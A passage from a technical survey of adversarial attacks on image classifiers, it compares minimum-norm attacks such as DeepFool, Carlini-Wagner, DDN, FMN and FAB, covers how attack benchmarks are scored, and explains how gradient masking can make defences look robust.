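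Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, addresses the same problem by shrinking the step size during the run and adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. These changes don't always help. When Doldo and colleagues compared the two attacks on seven CIFAR networks, plain PGD lowered accuracy more than Auto-PGD on five of them.

### From a fixed budget to a distance

If PGD succeeds with a budget of 8/255, the input margin of a correctly classified image is at most 8/255. But PGD keeps raising the loss within the budget, so the perturbation it returns is usually about as large as the budget allows. Images with input margins of 1/255 and 7/255 can therefore give the same result. If PGD fails, the margin could still be smaller or larger than 8/255.

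Bisection turns these yes-or-no results into an estimate. After a success at 8/255, one runs PGD again at 4/255, then at 2/255 if that succeeds or 6/255 if it fails, and continues halving the range in this way. After five of these additional runs, the range is a quarter of one intensity step wide. On the function $g$ from the previous section, whose boundary lies at distance 1.25 from the origin, bisection between 0 and 3 gives a success at 1.5, failures at 0.75 and 1.125, and a success at 1.3125.

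Only the upper end of the final range is a proved bound. If PGD misses an adversarial example at some budget, the search moves to larger budgets and may settle on a distance that is far too large. Bisection also multiplies the computation by the number of runs, which is a reason to use an attack that searches for the smallest distance directly.

### DeepFool

DeepFool applies the first-order estimate from the previous section repeatedly. At the current point $x_i$, it picks the class $l$ with the smallest ratio of margin to gradient norm, and moves to where the boundary with that class would be if the margin function were linear:

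$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{g_l(x_i)}{\|\nabla g_l(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g_l(x_i)$$

The length of this step equals that ratio. If the prediction hasn't changed, DeepFool recomputes the margins and gradients at the new point and takes another step. It stops when the class first changes and multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often end exactly on the boundary rather than past it.

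For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the step becomes

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{g_l(x_i)}{\|\nabla g_l(x_i)\|_1}\,\text{sign}(\nabla g_l(x_i))$$

This is an FGSM step against the margin function, with its size set by the first-order estimate instead of a budget.

For two classes, *DeepFool* relates the procedure to Newton's method, which finds where a function is zero by repeatedly following its tangent. Each step is the shortest one from the current point to the linearized boundary, but the sum of the steps is not guaranteed to be the smallest perturbation of the original image, as the paper acknowledges.

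The function $g(x_1, x_2) = 2 - x_1 - 3\max(0, x_1 - 1)$ shows one way DeepFool can fail. At the origin, the margin is 2 and the slope is −1, so DeepFool jumps to $x_1 = 2$. There $g$ equals −3, so the class has changed and the search stops. The final factor of 1.02 brings the reported distance to 2.04, which is 63% more than the true distance of 1.25. A second linearization would have corrected the error, because the slope at $x_1 = 2$ is −4 and the tangent there reaches zero at $2 - 3/4 = 1.25$.

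DeepFool does much better on the companion function $h$, which is steep at first and then flattens. Its first step goes to 0.5, where $h$ is still 0.75. The slope there is −1, so the second step lands on 1.25, and the reported distance is 1.275. The first-order estimate was far too small for $h$, but DeepFool takes another step when one is too short, although it has no similar correction for a step that is too long.

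### Carlini and Wagner's weighted penalty

Carlini and Wagner instead put the distance and the margin into one function and minimize it by gradient descent. Let $M(x)$ be the correct class's logit minus the highest competing logit, so that it is negative once the network misclassifies the image. The untargeted $\ell_2$ version of their attack minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max(M(x+\delta),\, -\kappa)$$

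The weight $c$ sets the importance of reducing the margin relative to keeping the perturbation small. With $\kappa = 0$, the margin term is zero once another class scores highest, leaving only the distance to minimize. With a larger $\kappa$, the mistake must be more confident, which usually requires a larger perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner keep pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing the altered image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and searching over $w$. This avoids clipping, which they found could interfere with optimizers that use momentum. They also found that building clipping into the objective could leave values stuck outside that range, where the gradient is zero.

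Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin after comparing seven loss functions on MNIST. With randomly chosen target classes, the logit version found an adversarial example every time, while the same formula with softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. They explain that logits change roughly in proportion to the distance moved towards an adversarial example, whereas the softmax probability stays almost flat and then changes suddenly. No single value of the weight $c$ can therefore balance the softmax loss against the distance throughout the search.

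If $c$ is too small, the attack stops before the class changes. If it is too large, the early steps reduce the margin as directly as possible, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest $c$ that succeeds usually works well. For 70% of images, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best for any $c$, and for 98% it was within 30%.

The attack must therefore search for $c$ separately for each image. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes one common rule. The search starts at $c = 0.001$ and multiplies $c$ by ten until an attack succeeds. It then bisects between the largest value that failed and the smallest that succeeded, for nine runs in all.

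On $g$, this search finds the right answer, but only after several failed runs. As long as $x_1$ is below 1, the objective is $x_1^2 + c(2 - x_1)$, which stops falling at $x_1 = c/2$. Gradient descent from the origin therefore gets stuck short of the boundary unless $c$ is above 2. At $c = 1$ it stops at $x_1 = 0.5$, where the objective is 1.75, even though the objective at the boundary is only about 1.56. The rule above fails at $c = 0.001$, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 before succeeding at $c = 10$, where descent continues until the margin term reaches zero at $x_1 = 1.25$.

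### DDN and FMN: adjusting a radius

The next attack drops the penalty weight and adjusts the size of the perturbation directly. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best weight for Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST varied from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ between images. Their attack, DDN, keeps a direction and a radius and updates them separately. Starting from a radius of 1, each step computes

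$$\delta_k = \delta_{k-1} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x_{k-1}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_{k-1}, y)\|_2}$$

$$\epsilon_k = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{if the network misclassifies } x_{k-1} \\ (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$x_k = x + \epsilon_k\,\frac{\delta_k}{\|\delta_k\|_2}$$

DDN then clips the pixel values and, at the end, returns the smallest successful perturbation. It uses only the direction of the cross-entropy gradient, because the gradient's length can grow by orders of magnitude as the image nears the boundary. It checks only whether the network misclassifies the image and ignores the size of the margin.

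On $g$, with $\gamma = 0.05$, the radius grows for five steps, from 1 to 1.276, which is past the boundary. It then alternates between shrinking to a radius where the attack fails and growing to one where it succeeds. Each pair of steps multiplies the radius by $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma) = 0.9975$, so the alternation refines the estimate by gradually reducing the successful radius, which reaches 1.251 at step 21.

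Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended this idea to the $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. Their attack, FMN, steps against the gradient of $M$ instead of using the cross-entropy. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the radius with the first-order estimate:

$$\epsilon_k = \|\delta_{k-1}\|_p + \frac{M(x_{k-1})}{\|\nabla M(x_{k-1})\|_q}$$

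After its first success, FMN scales the radius by a factor at each step, as DDN does. It multiplies the radius by $1+\gamma_k$ after a failure and by $1-\gamma_k$ after a success, when it also caps the radius at the norm of the smallest successful perturbation so far. $\gamma_k$ shrinks during the run, which reduces oscillation around the decision boundary.

FMN also projects differently from DDN, shortening the perturbation only if it exceeds the radius, while DDN always rescales it to the full radius. Pintor and colleagues found that constant rescaling hampers the search for a good direction under norms that favour changes to a few pixels.

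A poor first estimate slows FMN but doesn't determine its answer. On $g$, FMN's first radius is 2, the same overestimate that caused DeepFool's error. If the step size is large enough to reach that radius, the attack succeeds there and starts to shrink the radius. With $\gamma_k$ near 0.05, the radius falls below 1.25 on the tenth reduction, and FMN then converges on the boundary from both sides.

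### FAB and MarginAttack: staying near the original image

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keep DeepFool's linearization but pull the search back towards the original image. Like DeepFool, their attack, FAB, picks the class $l$ whose boundary appears closest from the current point $x_i$. It approximates that boundary by a flat surface, the set of points $z$ where

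$$g_l(x_i) + \nabla g_l(x_i)\cdot(z - x_i) = 0$$

Let $P(x_i)$ and $P(x)$ be the points on this surface closest to the current point and to the original image. FAB moves to a mixture of the two:

$$x_{i+1} = (1-a)\,P(x_i) + a\,P(x)$$

$$a = \min\left\{\frac{\|P(x_i) - x_i\|_p}{\|P(x_i) - x_i\|_p + \|P(x) - x\|_p},\; a_{max}\right\}$$

DeepFool always moves to $P(x_i)$. $P(x)$ would be the ideal answer if the linearization were exact, but it is most reliable near $x_i$. FAB therefore gives $P(x)$ little weight when the current point is close to the boundary, and never more than $a_{max}$, which Croce and Hein set to 0.1 in one of their tests. FAB also finds the closest points within the valid pixel range, whereas DeepFool ignores the range and clips afterwards. FAB can make each step slightly longer than the formula gives to help it cross the boundary.

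After a success, FAB saves the result, moves 10% of the way back to the original image, and linearizes again. DeepFool lacks this correction. On $g$, FAB's first step goes to 2, as DeepFool's does, but FAB then moves back to 1.8, where $g$ is −2.2 and the slope is −4. The new linearized boundary is at $1.8 - 2.2/4 = 1.25$. Both the current point and the origin project to 1.25, so without the extra step length FAB lands exactly on the boundary for any weight $a$.

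Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves FAB's result unchanged, because it multiplies the margins and their gradients equally. For PGD with the cross-entropy loss, scaling up the logits can by itself cause gradient masking. If the logits are large enough, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the computed gradient becomes zero and PGD can't update the input.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019) present MarginAttack in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*. The attack alternates between two steps. A restoration step moves the point toward the linearized boundary, as DeepFool does. A projection step then brings the point closer to the original image. In the $\ell_2$ version, the projection step moves along the boundary, in a direction that leaves the margin unchanged to first order.

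They prove that these moves converge to a locally smallest perturbation under certain conditions, including that the search is already near it and that the boundary doesn't curve too sharply. This perturbation may not be the smallest overall. The last moves are all restoration moves, so that the search ends with a misclassified image.

### What later variants repair

In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) identified two faults in DeepFool's perturbations. First, the perturbations often went past the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network, many still changed the prediction after being shrunk by almost 10%. Second, they were often at an angle to the gradient of the margin function at the boundary. The smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation is parallel to that gradient, because it meets a smooth boundary at a right angle.

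SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until it reaches a misclassified point $\tilde{x}$, computes the margin gradient $w$ there, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along $w$:

$$x_{new} = x + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x)\cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

If DeepFool's perturbation is $(3, 4)$, with length 5, and the gradient points along the second axis, projecting the perturbation onto the gradient direction gives $(0, 4)$, with length 4. This shorter perturbation may no longer change the class. If it doesn't, DeepFool starts again from the new point.

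This repair doesn't help on $g$, because DeepFool's perturbation already points straight at the boundary. The projection therefore leaves the perturbation at 2, and the search ends because the class has changed. SuperDeepFool corrects the direction, but it reduces overshooting only when the projection moves the point back into the original class.

The $\ell_0$ norm counts the changed pixel values. Slightly adjusting a value that has already changed almost never alters this count, so the norm's gradient gives no direction for reducing it. FMN therefore keeps only the largest changes, up to the current limit on their number, and undoes the rest. σ-zero, the 2024 attack by Cinà, Villani and colleagues, replaces the count with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can reduce. It also sets small changes to zero, with a threshold that it adapts during the run.

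Auto-PGD needed a separate run for every budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turned it into a minimum-norm attack for the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. The new attack sets its first radius to the margin-to-gradient estimate, which would again be 2 on $g$. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation, and after a failure, it expands the radius. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example so far.

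### Cost in forward and backward passes

Forward and backward passes through the network take most of an attack's time, so researchers count them to compare how much computation attacks use. The table gives the number of passes for one image, without random restarts. The figures come from different experiments and reflect typical settings, not the number of passes each attack needs to reach equally good results.

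| Attack | Use of the margin | Use of the gradient | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | sign of the loss gradient | 2 passes |
| PGD | none | sign of the loss gradient at every step | 2,000 passes for 1,000 steps at one budget |
| DeepFool | sets the step length | sets the step's direction and length | about 14 gradients |
| SuperDeepFool | as DeepFool | as DeepFool, plus a projection onto it | about 32 gradients |
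| Carlini–Wagner | a penalty to reduce | combined with the gradient of the distance | 4,500 passes for 9 runs of 250 steps |
| DDN | only whether the class has changed | direction of the loss gradient | 200 passes for 100 steps |
| FMN | sets the radius until the first success | direction, plus its norm until the first success | 2,000 passes for 1,000 steps |
| FAB | locates the linearized boundary | locates the linearized boundary | 3 passes per step |
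| MarginAttack | sets the length of restoration moves | sets both kinds of move | 1 backward pass per move |
| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD | sets the first radius | sets the first radius and the steps | 1,000 passes for 500 steps |

The running time of Carlini and Wagner's attack depends heavily on how thoroughly one searches for $c$. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they used 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps each, which comes to 400,000 passes per image. In Rony and colleagues' tests, DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in under ten minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took over 35 hours.

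Counts of backward passes can understate the computation needed to choose between classes. One backward pass gives the gradient of one score or one combination of scores, but DeepFool and FAB compare the boundaries with all competing classes. This takes a separate gradient for each class, or ten per step on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, unless the attack considers only the most likely classes. Croce and Hein count this as a single backward pass. MarginAttack reduces the computation by comparing classes only in its first few moves, since after that the closest class is usually the one with the highest logit.

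Zhang and colleagues also measured running times for a batch of 200 CIFAR-10 images, with 200 steps per run. FGSM took about 1 second, DeepFool 21, PGD 33 and MarginAttack 51. Carlini and Wagner's attack took 100 seconds with three values of $c$ and 350 with ten. The PGD time covers only one perturbation budget, so a bisection with five runs would take about 165 seconds.

PGD spends most of its time on attacks that fail. Doldo and colleagues found that successful attacks on 12 robust networks typically took two or three steps, while failed attacks used all 1,000 unless the program detected a loop and stopped. Stopping at loops as well as successes cut the total number of steps by up to 96% compared with stopping only at successes. The reduction was less than 2% for two of the networks, where PGD rarely entered a loop.

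A minimum-norm attack can also save time when computing the whole robustness curve, because one distance per image shows whether the attack succeeds at every budget. Scionis and colleagues' smallest combination of minimum-norm attacks uses at most 4,000 passes per image for the whole curve, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 for a single point.

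## How far attacks overestimate the smallest perturbation

On networks small enough to solve exactly, good attacks return perturbations on average 2% to 12% larger than necessary. For the much larger networks in robustness benchmarks, the true minimum is unknown, so researchers mostly have to compare attacks with one another. An attack can overestimate the distance because its search settled on an adversarial example that isn't the nearest one, or because of gradient masking, where the gradients don't lead to the nearby adversarial examples. Masking can cause far larger errors and make a fragile network look robust.

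### Comparisons with exact solutions

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the overestimate with Reluplex, a program that proves properties of ReLU networks. Given an image and a distance, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. The researchers started from a perturbation found by Carlini and Wagner's attack and bisected until the upper and lower bounds on the smallest perturbation were within 0.001 of each other. Unlike bisection with PGD, this proves both bounds.

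Their network classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy and had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For each of ten images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that produced each of the nine wrong labels, 90 searches in all. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of them. In these cases, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the smallest possible ones averaged 0.038. The average improvement per search was 11.6%, the same as on a second network, trained on adversarial examples, where 81 searches finished. The searches that finished may not be typical of the rest, particularly for the first network.

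In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. The attack had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. A small initial step towards the true nearest adversarial example corrected this. Random initial steps helped little, so random restarts may not fix such errors. The errors also clustered by image. For one image of a 9, the true minima were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's results.

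Combining attacks reduces the overestimate. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and kept the smallest perturbation for each image. These perturbations exceeded the exact distances by between 2.04% and 4.65% on average, and their sizes predicted the exact distances with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. On networks like these, a pool of attacks is therefore a good way to estimate which images are closest to the boundary, although it can't prove a minimum distance for any of them.

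### Why exact solutions do not scale

Once we fix which neurons in a ReLU network are on and which are off, the network is linear and the nearest boundary point is easy to compute. But a network with 72 ReLU neurons has $2^{72}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, on-off combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the work can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

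Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete. Their proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, so finding an adversarial example means finding values that make the formula true. A fast method for attacking every ReLU network would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The result concerns the worst case. Training might never produce the networks used in the proof, so many real networks could be easier to attack.

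Reluplex could handle networks of only a few hundred neurons. Measuring $\ell_1$ distances added another ReLU constraint for each of the 784 pixels, and only 6 of the 90 $\ell_1$ searches on the ordinary network finished. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that later solvers were more efficient. Faster solvers let researchers check more networks, but they don't remove the worst-case growth.

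### When theory bounds the error

For images close to the boundary, theory can limit the error without an exact solver. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, analyse a search that follows a straight line along the gradient at the image and finds the first boundary crossing with a root-finding method. On the earlier function $g$, this gives the exact distance, 1.25, because the direction is right and the search doesn't rely on the first-order estimate of the distance. In general, the boundary may be closer in another direction, so the distance along the line, $t(x)$, is an upper bound on the input margin.

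They prove that for any $\rho$ between $\sqrt{2}$ and 2, there is a radius $\sigma$ such that every image within $\ell_2$ distance $\sigma$ of the boundary satisfies

$$\frac{t(x)}{\rho} \leq d_{in}(x) \leq t(x)$$

When an image is near the boundary, the gradient at the image is almost parallel to the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and the boundary around that point is almost flat. The straight line from the image to the boundary along the gradient therefore can't be much longer than the shortest path.

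The theorem assumes that the margin function is smooth, that its gradient is never zero on the boundary, and that the boundary is bounded. ReLU networks have kinks, so the paper treats them as approximations of smooth functions. The radius depends on how quickly the gradient changes. For $\rho \approx 1.46$, it is at least about 0.13 times the smallest gradient norm near the boundary, divided by the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives there. A linear classifier's second derivatives are zero, so the bound holds at any distance.

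These quantities are hard to compute for a deep network, so Brau and colleagues estimated the radius from test images. With $\rho \approx 1.46$, they got 0.59 for an MNIST network and 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 network. The average distances to the boundary, estimated with a thorough attack rather than an exact solver, were about 1.33 and 0.49, so the bound wouldn't cover a typical image. When the researchers limited attacks to $t(x)/\rho$ on images inside the estimated radius, a few still succeeded, so the bound isn't proven to hold there.

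They also measured how much a quick attack can overestimate the smallest perturbation. DeepFool's average distance was 20% larger than the thorough attack's on a traffic-sign network and 47% larger on the CIFAR-10 network.

### Scoring attacks against the best known result

AttackBench, the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, replaces the unknown minimum with the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. These distances give a reference robustness curve. The optimality index then compares the area $A$ under one attack's curve with the area $A^*$ under the reference curve:

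$$\text{optimality} = \frac{a\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{a\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $a$ is the network's ordinary accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is the perturbation size at which the reference curve reaches zero. Both areas stop at $\varepsilon_0$. An attack scores 1 if its curve matches the reference and 0 if it never succeeds at sizes up to $\varepsilon_0$.

Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest distances that any attack finds are 1, 2, 3 and 4. One attack finds 1, 2, 4 and 6. The area under each curve equals the average distance, with distances above $\varepsilon_0 = 4$ counted as 4, so the area is 2.5 for the smallest distances and 2.75 for this attack. The attack's score is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or about 0.83.

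The index compares an attack with the best known attack, not with the true minimum. If the true distances in this example were 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the score would still be 0.83, and an attack that matched the reference would score 1 despite overestimating every distance by a factor of two. A score of 98% therefore doesn't mean an attack's distances are within 2% of the true minimum.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For fixed-budget attacks, they tried several perturbation sizes to find the smallest that worked. On CIFAR-10, the best average score for each norm ranged from 92.9% for DDN in $\ell_2$ to 98.4% for σ-zero in $\ell_0$. One implementation of DeepFool scored only 40.6% in $\ell_2$. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed smaller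 perturbations that others found.

The software can matter as much as the algorithm. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in $\ell_1$ with its original code but about 26% in another library, whose version used five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes before trying smaller perturbations. On ImageNet in $\ell_2$, the original code scored 36.2%, while a different library's version, which used a different loss function by default, scored 95.9%. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that a network that looks robust under a poor attack may be easy to fool with a better one, and advise users to check an implementation before relying on it.

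### AutoAttack and pools of attacks

RobustBench ranks models with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, FAB, and the black-box Square attack. Using the same attacks on every model makes results easier to compare, but the benchmark reports robust accuracy at only one perturbation size per norm.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with pools of minimum-norm attacks on 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. They chose the pools on 17 models and held out the other 13 for testing. A greedy algorithm repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack raised the average optimality index most per added pass. The pools had limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. They generalized well to the held-out models, where their average scores were within 0.4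 percentage points of those on the models used for selection.

The table compares the largest pool with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The last two columns use the standard perturbation sizes. A positive number in the last column means robust accuracy was lower under the pool than under AutoAttack.

| Norm | Pool's index at least as high | Pool's robust accuracy at least as low | Average difference in robust accuracy |
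|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The robust accuracy comparison is the stronger evidence, because each additional success is an actual adversarial example. The index is less neutral because its reference curve comes from the minimum-norm attacks themselves. The researchers also had to approximate AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten perturbation sizes and drawing straight lines between the results.

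For one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 20.3% robust accuracy at the standard $\ell_2$ perturbation size, and the largest pool reduced this to 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overestimated the model's robust accuracy by at least 4.8 points. In $\ell_\infty$, the norm studied most in robustness research, AutoAttack was usually slightly stronger than the pool at the standard size.

Rankings also depend on the perturbation size. When Scionis and colleagues varied the size in AutoAttack, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in $\ell_2$, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in $\ell_\infty$. Some models may have moved because scores differ little at sizes where nearly all models do well or nearly all fail.

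At the standard $\ell_2$ size of 0.5, one of the CIFAR-10 models had 70.3% robust accuracy and another, trained against three norms together, had 58.9%. Their robust-accuracy curves cross at a larger size, and the second model has a slightly larger area under its whole curve. Comparing areas doesn't settle which model is better either, because the area gives weight to large perturbations that may not matter in a particular use.

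The researchers suggest that a user can reject a new model early if its curve under a pool of attacks that takes little compute already lies below an established model's curve under the full pool. More computation can only lower the new model's curve, so it will stay below the established model's current curve. But the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it below the new model's, so the comparison doesn't prove which model is more robust.

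### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

The pools contain only gradient-based attacks, so all of them may fail together when a network's gradients are misleading, a problem called gradient masking. The optimality index would then compare one failed attack with another. Common causes of masking are a saturated softmax, a processing step with no useful derivative, and randomness. Masking also distorts Lipschitz estimates that rely on sampled gradients.

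Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, masked gradients by saturating the softmax. The method first trains a network that divides its logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. It then trains a second network, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. After training, the second network runs with $T = 1$. Its logits are large enough to give confident answers after division by $T$, so without the division its softmax receives inputs $T$ times larger than in training.

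With $T = 100$, logits that were 5.2, 3.1 and −0.4 after division become 520, 310 and −40. The second class's probability is then about $e^{-210}$, or $10^{-91}$, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient also becomes zero, as it does for any network with large enough logits, so an attack that uses it can't change the input.

Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation by attacking the logit margin, whose gradient doesn't depend on the softmax. They reported that distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their own attacks succeeded on every distilled network they tested. *IWA* (2021), a later paper on white-box attacks, also describes distilled networks as easy to break with this method.

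### Steps without useful derivatives

Some defences process the image before classifying it. Suppose one rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and the network's score falls by 3 for every unit increase in the rounded value. Raising a pixel from 0.52 to 0.62 lowers the score by 0.3. But the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel is zero at almost every point, because a tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the rounded value.

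Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner dealt with such steps in 2018 through backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute on the backward pass. If the processing step $q$ leaves the image nearly unchanged, the substitute can simply pass the gradient through:

$$\nabla_x f(q(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = q(x)}$$

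In the rounding example, this gives a slope of −3, the correct average rate of change. A poor substitute may make the attack fail, but it can't produce a false success, because the attacker checks the final image on the real defence.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated by PGD, did not rely on masked gradients.

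Exact solutions independently support that result on a small scale. Carlini and colleagues compared their two MNIST networks on the 35 searches that Reluplex finished for both. Adversarial training increased the average true distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165. Gradient masking can't explain this increase, because Reluplex doesn't rely on following gradients. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the distance was smaller after adversarial training.

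### Randomness and a defence that misled AutoAttack

If a defence randomly changes each image, for example by adding noise, every run gives a different gradient. A step that helps the attack under one random draw may hurt it under the next. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many draws to find a direction that works on average.

A recent defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" hinders gradient-based attacks with both randomness and a selection rule. It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and collects predictions from several layers of the network. The rule, called CrossMax, then rescales these predictions and uses the third-highest score for each class. The gradient passes only through the selected scores, and the selection can change with the image.

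In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked the defense with known techniques. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images under perturbations of $\ell_\infty$ size 8/255, averaged over ten runs. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Starting with the row where CrossMax is replaced, each row adds to the attack in the row above.

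| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| CrossMax replaced by an average during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, a different loss and further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a simple average made the largest difference. The attackers found perturbations on this modified version and then tested them on the real defence. This worked better than attacking the real defence directly, even though the direct attack had access to the exact model. AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 50 percentage points.

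The defence had seemed convincing partly because large perturbations made images look like the target class, as they often do for robust networks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this resemblance isn't reliable evidence of robustness. To test the original evaluation's attack, they also retrained the last layer so that every image was sure to have a nearby adversarial example. The attack found one for only 60% of images, which showed that it was too weak.

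The first version of their own paper erred in the opposite direction, because a bug allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the limit and made the defence look weaker than it was. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the mistake. The corrected evaluation saves the altered images and uses a separate program to check the size of the perturbations and their effect on the original defence.

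### Warning signs of masking

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested several warning signs, most of them from the 2018 work on masked gradients. A black-box attack shouldn't beat a good white-box attack, since it has less information. Accuracy should fall as the allowed perturbation grows and reach zero when there is no limit, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same grey square. Gomes adds that one-step and many-step attacks shouldn't give very different results.

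The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of the models. SPSA is a black-box attack. Gomes judges that the last four models have masked gradients.

| Model | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on PGD examples (8/255) | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
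| Trained on FGSM examples (16/255) | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

The unlimited attack revealed a problem only with Adversarial Interpolation. Comparing SPSA with PGD was no more informative, because SPSA was either weaker or only half a point stronger. For the last two models, the slow decline in accuracy under PGD was more informative. When the perturbation limit doubled, their accuracy fell by only 3.5 and 6 points, compared with 21.5 points for the model trained on PGD examples.

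A large gap between FGSM and AutoAttack picks out all four masked models, but it also wrongly flags the ordinary ResNet-18, which has no defence. Its gap is 43 points, compared with 37 for Adversarial Interpolation. FGSM can fail because the loss curves sharply, even when PGD succeeds. Gomes also measured how closely the FGSM and PGD perturbations align. This separated the masked models from successful defences, but alignment was as low for the ordinary ResNet-18 as for the worst masked models.

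Masking can arise without any deliberate obstacle, as it did in the model trained on FGSM examples. Training made the loss rise sharply along the gradient near the image and then fall again, so a single large step fails. The model's accuracy under FGSM was higher than its ordinary accuracy of 71%, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

Masking can also appear in networks that weren't built as defences. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for voting ballots, one network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack that could change every pixel by its full range, when its accuracy should have fallen to zero. The researchers attributed the failure to masking with the cross-entropy loss and turned to refining Auto-PGD. The unlimited attack clearly revealed the problem here, but Gomes's results show that passing the same test is weak evidence that a network's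 gradients are sound.

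## How the Lipschitz constant of a trained network is estimated

Researchers estimate a trained network's Lipschitz constant either by proving an upper bound from its weights or by sampling gradients and estimating how large they can get. If the estimate is too low, the robustness radius computed from it may contain adversarial examples. An overestimate makes the radius smaller than necessary but still valid.

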